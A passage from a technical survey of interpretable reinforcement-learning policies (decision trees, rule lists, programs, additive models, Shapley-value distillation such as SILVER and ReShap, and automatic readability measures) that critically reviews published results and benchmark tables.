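Another option is to train the tree on reward, as one would train a network. But a tree's yes-or-no tests, like the HyperCombinator's hard choice of rule, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Many researchers therefore train a "soft" tree, in which each test weighs all the features and sends the state partly left and partly right, and afterwards convert it to a tree with ordinary yes-or-no tests.

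The conversion can ruin the policy. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues trained a soft tree whose average return on Lunar Lander fell from 289 to −127 after conversion. On a lane-keeping task, the return of another such tree fell from 470 to about −39,800.

Their own trees, called ICCTs, use hard tests throughout training. Each test keeps only its most heavily weighted feature and gives a yes or a no. The straight-through estimator again supplies an approximate gradient. A leaf can hold a constant action or a linear formula, and the designer decides how many features the formula may use. The results on Lunar Lander, averaged over five runs, show what each choice is worth:

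| Policy | Leaves | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation tree, without DAgger | 256 | 1,022 | −285.5 |
| Imitation tree, with DAgger | 32 | 126 | 184.7 |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 32 | 157 | 192.4 |
| ICCT, one feature per formula | 8 | 69 | 190.1 |
| ICCT, two features | 8 | 101 | 258.4 |
| ICCT, three features | 8 | 133 | 275.8 |
| ICCT, all eight features | 8 | 165 | 300.5 |
| Small network | – | 222 | 288.7 |
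| Large network | – | 68,610 | 298.5 |

The best tree matches the large network's return, but only when each of its eight leaves holds two full linear formulas, one for each engine control. With one feature per formula, the tree is much easier to read but loses about a third of the return. In the table, a network with 222 parameters also comes within 10 points of one with 68,610, so the task may not need a large policy of any kind.

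Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage over networks in one driving task, a ring road with several lanes. Their best tree scored 1,281, and the three networks scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012. The 33% corresponds to the tree's advantage over the average of the three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters. Its advantage over the best network is 3%. Direct training doesn't always beat imitation. On a figure-of-eight road, a 16-leaf imitation tree with constant actions scored 1,114, slightly ahead of the large network at 1,104 and the best ICCT at 1,089.

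The coefficients in a linear leaf serve as feature attributions, with the same limits as in other switching policies. A constant leaf has no coefficients, so the only attribution is the list of tests on the path to it.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that uses PPO to train trees with constant leaves. It applies hard tests with a straight-through gradient, and only its critic is a neural network. Training is delicate because changing the test at the top of a tree can redirect almost every state, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on. The trees averaged about 50 nodes.

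Marton and colleagues report that their tree policies earn returns comparable to those of neural networks in most environments, and higher returns where the inputs are categorical rather than continuous. This fits the structure of the trees, since a test on one feature separates categories cleanly, but a series of such tests can only approximate a diagonal boundary in steps. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports significantly higher rewards than other tree methods on several tasks, especially Lunar Lander and a pendulum with continuous actions.

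ICCTs have a fixed number of leaves, which may be more than the task needs. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis by Hellouin de Menibus (2025), adds learnable gates that remove uninformative branches during training. The method averaged 285 on Lunar Lander, compared with 287 for a network, and produced trees with as few as one to three leaves across its benchmarks, but it needs more training samples. A tree with one linear leaf is a linear policy, so some of these tasks may not need a tree. The thesis also proves that such trees can approximate any function, but a proof of that kind requires the tree to grow as large as necessary, so it has little bearing on a tree with three leaves.

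### Rule lists

A rule list is a tree with a single long branch. The policy checks the rules in order and takes the action of the first one that applies. The list is harder to read than it seems because each rule after the first depends on the ones before it. The third rule, for example, matters only in states where the first two don't apply.

Shahnazari and colleagues evolve such lists in BASIL, scoring each by its average return minus a penalty for every test it contains. The search starts from 200 random lists. It copies, mutates and recombines the best quarter for up to 500 generations, and an archive preserves good lists of different lengths. On cart-pole the result tied with a DQN at 500 points. On the other two tasks BASIL came out ahead:

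| Task | BASIL | DQN | Size of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 tests |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 tests |

In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-jointed pendulum up to a given height. Both tasks subtract a point per step, so a score closer to zero is better.

These gaps probably make BASIL look better than it is. The DQN's Mountain Car score is from when it first passed the usual success threshold of −110, and nothing suggests it had finished improving. Each BASIL score comes from a single typical run, with no measure of variation across runs.

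The lists are simpler than they look. For Mountain Car, the first rule pushes right if the car is moving right. The next three rules cover every remaining state, so the fifth never applies. Those three push left unless the car is high on the right-hand slope and moving left at its maximum speed. In practice, the policy is to push in the direction the car is already moving, which takes one test instead of seven.

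The Acrobot list has similar padding. Its first rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and its third rule gives the same action as the default. That leaves one rule with two tests. The penalty on tests was meant to remove such clutter but evidently didn't. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe each Acrobot rule as a distinct pattern of behaviour. Readers can check that claim against the printed rules, which they couldn't do with a DQN.

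### Programs

Programs allow arithmetic, memory and nested conditions, so there are a great many possible policies. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) limits the search with a sketch, a template with blanks for the algorithm to fill in. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed the program to switch between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that respond to the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The algorithm first trains a neural driver, then searches for the program whose actions are closest to the driver's, adding states that the program reaches on its own to the comparison.

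| Policy | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 s | 109.7 s |
| Program | 61.6 s | 158.9 s |
| Program without if-statements | 61.6 s | 165.1 s |
| Program found without the neural driver | 127.1 s | None within 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

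Verma and colleagues also tested the programs and networks on four tracks not used in training. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also steered more smoothly. Restricting a policy's form can stop it from fitting the peculiarities of one track, and comparing only lap times or returns from training misses this benefit.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that distils a network into a tree and prints it as a Python program, without needing a sketch. The tree's tests can use single features or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. These differences were essential on Atari games, where trees that tested one feature at a time never came close to the networks' return.

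With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. On simulated robots, they matched the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Walker2d or Hopper, which have to keep their balance. The programs also clearly failed on the Atari game Tennis. Kohler and colleagues trained separate 32-node programs for the two sides of the net and added one test to choose between them. This combination did better than a single 64-node program, so the ordinary tree-fitting algorithm, which chooses tests one at a time without looking ahead, had failed to find a good tree of that size.

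They also compared VIPER's weighting with plain DAgger on Atari Pong and found no difference on average at a given number of nodes. This contradicts Bastani and colleagues, who claimed that the weighting gives smaller trees but used their own version of Pong and only single-feature tests in their trees.

A program is easy to correct. In the game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, but the reward doesn't encourage the agent to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

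However, a program can imitate a policy perfectly and still be unclear. INTERPRETER reproduced every action of a human expert's fertiliser schedule, but its program is much harder to understand than the schedule. The schedule gives 27, 35 and 54 units on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program subtracts the number of days from the amount of nitrogen, and in another test subtracts the weight of the plants.

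*Scheduling That Speaks* applies programs to job-shop scheduling, which means ordering jobs on machines so that all of them finish as early as possible. Its method, ProRL, chooses at each step among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". The conditions in its programs are weighted sums of five quantities, including the share of machines that are free. ProRL searches for programs without imitating a network. It changes a program's structure at random, tunes the weights by Bayesian optimisation (which uses past results to choose the next weights to try), and keeps the best program.

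The depth limit of four has some theory behind it. If V\* is the best possible value and Vᵖ is the value of the best program of depth d, then

|V\*(s) − Vᵖ(s)| ≤ (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ.

L_V and L_Q measure how quickly the best values change between neighbouring states. Each test shrinks the regions of the state space by a factor c, which is below 1, so the error falls exponentially with depth, but c may be close to 1. The proof relies on the diameter of each region shrinking, and halving the range of one quantity out of five reduces the diameter by only about 8%. Four such cuts, each on a different quantity, still leave 63% of the original diameter. The bound explains why depth helps, but it doesn't show that four levels are enough.

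ProRL produced schedules closer to the best known ones than a PPO network choosing among the same five rules did, on all 16 sets of benchmark problems. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for PPO. Neural methods that build or improve whole schedules compared better with ProRL than PPO did. On the smallest problems in the same benchmark, the best of these methods produced schedules 6.5% longer than the best known ones, compared with 9.1% for ProRL.

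ProRL's advantage over PPO probably comes more from training than from the form of the policy. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard for PPO to learn which choices helped. On every set, ProRL after 100 episodes outperformed PPO after 10,000. Both methods trained separately on each problem, so these results don't measure how well one program would schedule a new set of jobs.

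### Sums of one-variable functions

Trees and programs explain a decision by the path that led to it. An additive policy has no paths. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves:

u = ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂) + … + ψₙ(xₙ).

A linear policy is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn the curves from data. They are named after the theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. That construction uses two layers of curves, and a single layer can represent far fewer functions. For example, it can't represent a policy that pushes towards a target in one situation and away from it in another, because that requires one input to reverse the effect of a second.

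A single-layer additive network comes close to having all four properties. Its curves are a complete global explanation, a person can look up each input's contribution and add them up, and the contributions change gradually if the curves are smooth. Feature attribution is also unusually simple because, under the marginal rule, an input's Shapley value is the current height of its curve minus the curve's average height.

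Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a one-layer KAN with PPO to divide a company's traffic between a private link and the public internet. The policy has ten inputs, including the load, delay and packet loss on each link. Its output runs from −1, which favours the internet, to 1, which favours the private link, with anything beyond those limits cut off. They then replaced the learned curves with simple formulas. The table gives average rewards over 100 simulated episodes for two versions of the reward:

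| Policy | Throughput reward | Packet-loss reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO network | −6.28 | −13.13 |
| One-layer KAN | −6.27 | −13.28 |
| KAN with simple formulas | −6.31 | −13.56 |

The largest gap is about 3%, far smaller than the variation between episodes. One of the formulas for the packet-loss reward is

u ≈ 1.9 − 1.1(2c/3 + 1)² − 0.4b + 10d/3 + 0.1m,

where c is the recent change in demand, b is the load on the internet link, d is its delay and m is its utilisation. With every input at zero, u is 0.8, so most traffic goes to the private link. Rising demand moves traffic to the internet, and delay there moves it back.

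The throughput formula strangely sends more traffic to the internet link when packet loss on that link rises. Singh and colleagues call the effect negligible because loss never exceeds about 0.15. At that level the term shifts the output by 0.14 on a scale that spans 2, which is small but not negligible. The inputs are also strongly related, since load, delay and loss tend to rise together. Training can therefore divide an effect arbitrarily among several curves, so the direction of one curve may mean little by itself.

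### How much return a surrogate can lose

Several of these policies are distilled, and a simple surrogate usually can't copy everything its expert does. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, adapt an earlier theorem to set a limit on the damage. If J is the expected return, E the expert and I the interpretable surrogate, then

J(I) − J(E) ≥ A − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D².

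A is the advantage of the surrogate's actions, Q(s, a) − V(s) as estimated by the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. It is negative when the surrogate's actions are worse on average than the expert's. D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. The formula assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

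The first term is why a surrogate should match the expert in the states where a wrong action reduces return the most. Suppose an expert spends 90% of its time in calm states, where a wrong action loses 0.01 points, and 10% in critical states, where it loses 5. A surrogate that can match the expert only in the calm states has 90% fidelity and loses an average of 0.5 points per step, while one that matches it only in the critical states has 10% fidelity and loses 0.009.

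The second term is necessary because a surrogate that acts differently from the expert will reach different states. Bastani and colleagues have an exact formula without such a term, in which the return lost over an episode equals the number of steps times the average of V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)). But that average is over the states the surrogate visits, which are unknown until it runs. Dispoto and colleagues instead average over the expert's recorded states, and the D² term allows for the difference in states.

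The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee at ordinary discount factors. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, while the multiplier of D² is 495,000. The bound therefore guarantees something only if the surrogate's action probabilities differ from the expert's by less than a total of about 0.014 in every state. If a deterministic surrogate picks a different action from a deterministic expert in just one state, D = 2 and the bound allows a loss in return of nearly two million.

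The advantage, A, works better as a guide to training. Dispoto and colleagues fit linear surrogates by increasing A while penalising differences from the expert's action probabilities. Unlike VIPER, their method needs no further queries to the expert after the initial recordings. They tested it on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. Plain imitation came close to the expert's return. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and made it less variable, because the surrogate no longer had to copy arbitrary choices between equivalent actions. In Mountain Car, where small errors do little harm, plain imitation was enough.

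### A wind farm's balancing costs

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, applied a similar idea to an industrial problem. A wind farm sells its output in advance based on a forecast and pays for deviations that make the grid's imbalance worse. It can reduce these costs by producing less when the grid has too much power, but the price is known only after each 15-minute period. The researchers trained a neural controller with SAC on 18 months of data from the Belgian grid and a 370-megawatt offshore farm. They then distilled it and tested the results in simulation on data from the following six months.

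Their surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves for single inputs and heat maps for pairs of inputs. The heat maps let one input change the effect of another, which a one-layer KAN can't do. In the value-weighted version, mistakes count for more in training where the neural controller's actions earned much more profit than a simple price rule.

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per period) | Reduction |
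|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Price rule common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree of depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, expert-chosen terms | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, with value weighting | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural controller (SAC) | 0.21 | 93% |

Weighting cut the remaining cost by about 8%, while the statistical fit to the neural controller's actions stayed the same, with an R² of 0.57. This matches the theory's prediction that return can improve even when average fidelity does not. The effect is modest, and Bruninx and colleagues don't report how much it varies between training runs. Their weights also differ from the advantages in the bound. A period can be very profitable because prices were unusual, even if the exact action made little difference. Subtracting the profit of the price rule only partly corrects for this.

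Most of the gap between the final model and the neural controller comes from the choice of terms. Replacing the network with the full 15-term additive model raised the cost by €0.15, and restricting that model to the seven terms experts could justify raised it by another €0.27. One of the rejected curves would have made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecast error, whatever the grid needed. This behaviour was visible in the full model, but a market expert couldn't have defended it to the grid operator.

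### Different baselines, inputs and size limits

These experiments can't be used to rank the policy classes, because nobody has trained all of them on the same tasks. Even results on tasks with the same name may not be comparable. On Lunar Lander, the neural baseline scored 162 in Deproost and colleagues' work, 287 in the SPLIT-PO thesis and 298.5 in Paleja and colleagues' experiments. Deproost and colleagues' surrogate kept 96% of its network's return but scored only about half as much as the best ICCT, so a small gap between a surrogate and its network may only mean that the network was weak.

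The return also depends partly on the inputs. INTERPRETER receives the coordinates of the objects on the screen, ProRL receives five summary quantities and five ready-made scheduling rules, and the wind-farm model has five inputs that specialists understand. By choosing these inputs, the designers solve much of the problem before training starts, and the return doesn't measure how much they contributed. Designers can also leave out essential information. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent in Seaquest can't learn to surface for air if the oxygen level isn't among its inputs, and that some methods for extracting objects treat the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze as background.

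Finally, the measured loss in return from using a readable policy depends on how large researchers allow the policy to be. On Lunar Lander, an ICCT with eight leaves scores 108 points below the large network when each formula may use one feature, and 2 points above it when each may use all eight. The loss from using a tree therefore has no single value, even on one task with one training method. A curve of return against size would be more informative, but it requires a measure of size that allows fair comparison between thresholds, coefficients and lines of code.

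## From feature attributions to a readable policy

Distillation replaces a network with a simpler model, which often achieves a lower return. Researchers who use feature attributions keep the network and try to explain it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek chose this approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) because they expected the most useful agents to depend on large networks, and simpler substitutes such as decision trees can represent less. But a set of Shapley values covers only one decision, so understanding the whole policy requires combining a great many of them.

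### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the 2025 version of their framework, Beechey and colleagues calculate three sets of Shapley values for each state. The sets differ in the meaning of v(C), the quantity expected when only the features in C are known.

- For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action, averaged over the states that match the known features.
- For outcomes, v(C) is the return the agent would get if it had to act on those features alone whenever it visited this state, while acting normally everywhere else.
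- For predictions, v(C) is an observer's estimate of the return from the known features. The agent's behaviour stays the same.

One example is a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. It guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is correct. This clue gets a large positive value for behaviour and for outcomes, because it narrows the code to AB or BA and so helps the agent choose well. For predictions the value is large and negative, because a clue of zero would have left only BB, which is better for the agent than having two possible codes.

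Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's estimates of return, but this explains only the agent's predictions. Beechey and colleagues use Tic-Tac-Toe to show that it can be a misleading account of behaviour. Their agent plays a perfect opponent and must block a winning line. In the explanation of outcomes, the opponent's two marks get the highest values, as they should. In the explanation of predictions, every square gets zero, because every position leads to a draw and no square helps to predict the result.

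The numbers are also easy to over-interpret. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and give an example from their own 2023 paper. They accidentally swapped the values for two coordinates in a taxi-driving task and published a discussion of the swapped numbers. They later judged the discussion "not entirely incorrect" but said it misrepresented the contributions.

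### Combining many decisions

Calculating attributions for thousands of states is becoming practical. Beechey and Şimşek's trained networks estimate a state's Shapley values in a single pass, without repeated sampling. Saulières treats SHAP values (the standard family of approximations to Shapley values) as an explanation of the policy when researchers compute them for every state in one or more episodes. But that many local explanations still need to be summarized.

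Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's behaviour values average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, whatever the policy, so the average can't serve as a summary. This is because v(C), averaged over those states, equals the overall probability of the action for every set C. Learning another feature raises the expected probability in some states and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel. The values for predictions also average zero. Outcome values can have a non-zero average, but Beechey and colleagues aren't sure that it means anything useful.

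Researchers therefore usually average the absolute values, which ranks the features but loses the direction of each effect, as with the switching policy. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial air compressors, also includes scatter plots of each feature's SHAP value against the feature itself. An engineer can use them to check whether the controller's response to pressure, for example, makes physical sense.

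For an additive policy, such plots are a complete global explanation, because under the marginal rule they reproduce its curves up to a constant. They are incomplete when features interact. In the switching policy u = ±2x₁, whose sign depends on x₂, the value attributed to x₁ when x₁ = 0.5 is 0.5 in some states and −0.5 in others. The plot would show both values at x₁ = 0.5, but not that x₂ determines which one applies.

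Another approach is to disable a feature and measure the policy again. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for networks that recommend treatment, cutting all connections from one input and recalculating quantities such as the patient's probability of survival. This has the same effect as fixing the input at zero, so the result depends on whether zero is a realistic value. The study also shuffles a feature's values between states and measures how much the chosen actions change. Both methods show which inputs matter to the policy as a whole, and the survival measure captures consequences that a single-step attribution misses. But a ranking of inputs doesn't determine the action in any state, so it isn't a global explanation.

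### How SILVER turns attributions into a rule

Li and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method in January 2025, now known as SILVER. It uses Shapley values to construct a policy that a person can read and run:

1. Run the trained network for a number of episodes (100 in cart-pole) and record the states it visits.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of all the features in each state. In cart-pole this gives a vector of four numbers.
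3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. The algorithm, k-means, puts each vector in the cluster with the nearest average and then updates the averages until they settle.
4. For each pair of clusters, find a vector about equally far from both averages. This is a boundary point.
5. Look up the state that produced this vector.
6. Fit a linear function to the boundary states, and choose the action according to the function's sign.

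Taken literally, these steps produce one boundary point for each pair of actions, so cart-pole, which has two actions, gets only one. One point can't determine a linear boundary in four measurements. Li and colleagues refer to cart-pole's boundary points in the plural, so their program presumably selects more than one.

A bigger problem is that the Shapley values may not contribute anything. Li and colleagues' proof relies on the efficiency axiom, under which the values in each vector sum to the action minus the average action. If the actions are 0 and 1 and the network chooses each half the time, every vector sums to −0.5 or 0.5. At best, the clusters recover the actions, which the researchers could have recorded when they ran the network.

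There is also no general reason for the boundary points to come from states near the policy's real boundary. Suppose a policy has one input and pushes right whenever x > 0. The Shapley value is 0.5 at both x = 0.01 and x = 2, so it can't be used in step 4 to identify which state is closer to the switch. With more inputs, the individual values vary between states that share an action, but their sum stays the same.

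The method makes more sense for a policy that outputs probabilities. The sum then changes gradually with the probability of pushing right. A state where this probability is near one half is on the boundary, but a researcher could find such states by reading the network's probabilities directly.

### Results on cart-pole and Mountain Car

Li and colleagues tested SILVER on networks trained with DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), another standard algorithm. These are the cart-pole rules, rearranged to show when the policy pushes right:

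| Original agent | Push right if |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.5x + 0.687v + 1.09θ + ω ≥ −0.018 |
| PPO | 0.193x + 0.523v + θ + ω ≥ 0.0014 |
| A2C | 0.4875x + 0.9811v + 1.09θ + ω ≥ 0 |

All three scored 500 in a test of ten episodes and are easy to read. The positive weight on x brings the cart back towards the centre indirectly. When the cart is right of centre, the weight pushes it further right, which tips the pole to the left, and the cart then moves left to stay under it.

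Like any linear policy with few inputs, these rules have all four properties, whatever method produced them.

The Mountain Car results are puzzling. Li and colleagues report that the rules derived from PPO and A2C outperformed the original networks, while the one derived from DQN did slightly worse. The printed rules are:

| Original agent | Push right if |
|---|---|
| DQN | v ≥ 0.013x + 0.0033 |
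| PPO | v ≥ 0.35x − 0.3 |
| A2C | v ≥ 0.003x − 0.12 |

The DQN rule is roughly to push in the direction the car is already moving, which is a good strategy. The PPO and A2C rules push right in every state. In this task v never falls below −0.07 and x never exceeds 0.6, so the right-hand side is at most −0.09 for PPO and about −0.12 for A2C. A car that always pushes right never gets out of the valley, because its engine is too weak. The printed PPO and A2C formulas therefore can't be the policies that produced the reported returns, unless they apply to rescaled measurements. The project's web page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, gives the PPO formula as its example of an equation that people can validate, but the formula as printed fails that validation.

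Li and colleagues also describe their policies as more stable, meaning that their returns had a smaller standard deviation than those of the original networks. According to the project page, variance fell by 23%. With ten episodes per policy, an estimate of variance is typically off by almost half, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### More than two actions

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and Road Runner with 18. With so many actions, a state's Shapley vector may lie near several clusters, so its position no longer indicates which action to take. They therefore use Shapley values only to select the boundary states, and label each state with the action the trained network would take there.

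Only one boundary point is selected per pair of clusters, which gives 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner out of all the states in 1,000 episodes. Each state has 16 features, so a linear formula has 17 coefficients. In the Ms. Pac-Man example for PPO, logistic regression uses a separate formula for each of four actions, so it fits 68 coefficients to 36 states.

The published boundary states for the Ms. Pac-Man DQN also suggest that the clusters don't correspond to actions. If the rows follow the algorithm's order, the first eight states lie between the first cluster and each of the eight others. If every cluster stood for a different action, only the first cluster's action could appear more than once among the labels, but action 6 appears four times and action 7 three times.

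Even so, the trees derived from PPO on Ms. Pac-Man and from DQN and A2C on Road Runner slightly outperformed the original networks. Fidelity predicted return poorly. The logistic regression for PPO on Ms. Pac-Man matched 82.9% of the network's actions but had a low return, while the DQN tree on Road Runner matched only 54.7% and had a higher return than the network.

### ReShap fits the surrogate directly

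In *ReShap*, which also builds on SILVER, Qian and colleagues drop the clusters and boundary points. They run the network for 1,000 episodes, record every state and action, and fit a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to all the recorded data. They still calculate SHAP values, but these "are not used to sub-select the training states" and don't affect the labels or the fitting. The method is ordinary distillation, with a separate attribution analysis of the same network.

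The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original network's. It leaves out A2C on the two Atari games, where the network took the same action in every state and any surrogate could copy it.

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
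| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's code number and rounds the result. In Lunar Lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A surrogate whose prediction falls halfway between left and right will therefore fire the main engine. Beechey and colleagues point out a similar flaw in studies that compute Shapley values from averaged action codes, so they compute Shapley values for the probability of each action instead.

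The most useful result is probably the logistic regression for PPO on Lunar Lander, which kept 99.1% of the return with four formulas of nine coefficients each. The 198.4% for DQN is less impressive, since it suggests the original network was poor. Percentages also become extreme when the original return is close to zero. In that experiment the tree matched more of the network's actions than the logistic regression did, 78.0% against 73.0%, but earned less than a quarter as much return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary.

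The published trees stop at a depth of three, but the reported returns come from unpruned trees. An unpruned tree fitted to hundreds of thousands of states can have thousands of leaves, so those returns don't apply to the trees a person can read.

### What the attributions add

Qian and colleagues present ReShap as a way to provide both a readable policy and an explanation of its decisions. It does provide both, but separately, since skipping the SHAP step would leave the surrogate unchanged. The good returns are therefore evidence for distillation but don't show that attributions can be built up into a global explanation.

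The cart-pole comparison in *ReShap* points the same way. Linear rules fitted to all the recorded states performed about as well as SILVER's over 100 episodes. Qian and colleagues trained new agents, but the SILVER coefficients they report are identical to those Li and colleagues had published, so this isn't a clean test. A better test would compare a surrogate fitted to states chosen by Shapley values with the same kind of surrogate fitted to an equal number of states chosen at random or by the network's uncertainty.

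Because they are kept separate, the SHAP values and the surrogate can also disagree. The SHAP values explain the network's action, so they don't explain the surrogate's action where the two differ. For the Lunar Lander DQN, the tree surrogate chooses a different action in 22% of states. The SHAP values rank vertical speed as that agent's most influential feature, but its coefficient in the linear surrogate is only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for altitude. The linear surrogate is a very bad copy of the network, so the SHAP ranking may well be right, but a reader given both explanations would get contradictory accounts of the agent.

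On the Atari games, neither product is readable in the ordinary sense. The inputs are 16 numbers that a convolutional network extracts from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these have no explicit meaning. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. A person can follow these steps but can't tell from them whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the path into words, it restated the three comparisons. Attribution doesn't help either, since a large Shapley value for feature 13 only shows that an unexplained number influenced the choice of action. Qian and colleagues hope to obtain meaningful features from models that combine vision and language.

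The surrogates are readable in Lunar Lander, where the inputs are physical quantities. One branch of the pruned PPO tree fires the main engine when the vertical velocity is −0.1 or lower and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. An engineer can compare that rule with the physics of landing. The rule is clear because of the simulator's inputs and the tree's form, and it would be the same without the Shapley values.

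## Automatic measures of how readable a policy is

Trees, linear rules and networks have different kinds of parts (thresholds, coefficients and weights), so counting the parts doesn't show which is easiest to read. Tests with people would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and it is impractical to test every policy when an algorithm searches through thousands. Several research groups have therefore looked for a number that tracks readability and that a computer can calculate for any policy.

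### Speed and size in place of a reader

The largest attempt, a 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, uses a policy's size in bytes and its computing time as stand-ins for simulatability. Both measures apply to any policy that runs on a computer.

To make the timings comparable, the researchers first "unfold" each policy into plain Python. Running the cart-pole leaderboard rule, by computer or by hand, then takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison. Running Vos and Verwer's cart-pole network takes thousands of multiplications and additions, plus 128 evaluations of tanh.

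Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into 15 classes of policy: a linear policy, several sizes of ordinary and oblique tree, and several small networks. At each branch, an ordinary tree tests one input, while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of the inputs. The tasks ranged from cart-pole to simulated robots and Atari games, and the evaluation covered about 40,000 policies.

The measures were validated by comparing their rankings with earlier user studies, in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The unfolded programs led to similar conclusions. This coarse check shows that the measures put broad families of models in a sensible order, but not that a policy with half the computing time is twice as easy to read, or that the measures can separate two trees of similar size.

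More direct evidence for the time measure comes from classifiers. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted a model's operations and had 1,000 people do the calculations themselves. People took longer when there were more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Computing time therefore seems a reasonable guide to how long a reader will take, but a weaker guide to whether the reader will get the right answer.

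### No class of policy is best everywhere

The type of policy that gave the best trade-off between readability and return depended on the task. It was a small network on Lunar Lander and an oblique tree on Pong. Policies on Lunar Lander could become considerably simpler before their return fell, and on some tasks simplification raised the return. Verma and colleagues found something similar on unfamiliar racetracks, where the restricted form of their programs seemed to prevent overfitting.

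Fairly readable policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, a running robot task with 17 inputs. None of the 15 policy classes solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict how readable good policies are from features of the task, and the most useful predictor was the number of state dimensions.

That relationship is partly arithmetic, because a linear policy needs a coefficient for every pair of input and action. It has 102 coefficients on HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and six motors, and 3,240 on Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions. A tree can ignore most of its inputs, so a large state needn't produce a large tree. The number of inputs also depends on how the designers encode the screen, since every object they list adds coordinates.

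Another response to Seaquest is to make only part of the policy readable. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, present NEXUS, in which a short program picks a skill, such as surfacing or rescuing divers, and a neural network carries it out. They compare it with NUDGE, an earlier system whose logical rules choose the joystick actions directly:

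| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, program picks the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, program shortlists skills and a network picks | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

Emunds and colleagues say that these figures leave out the neural skills. If someone unfolded NEXUS by Kohler and colleagues' method, the skills would become long programs too, and most of its advantage over an ordinary network would disappear. The figures do support the narrower claim that a person can easily follow why the submarine heads for the surface, but how it steers on the way up is still opaque.

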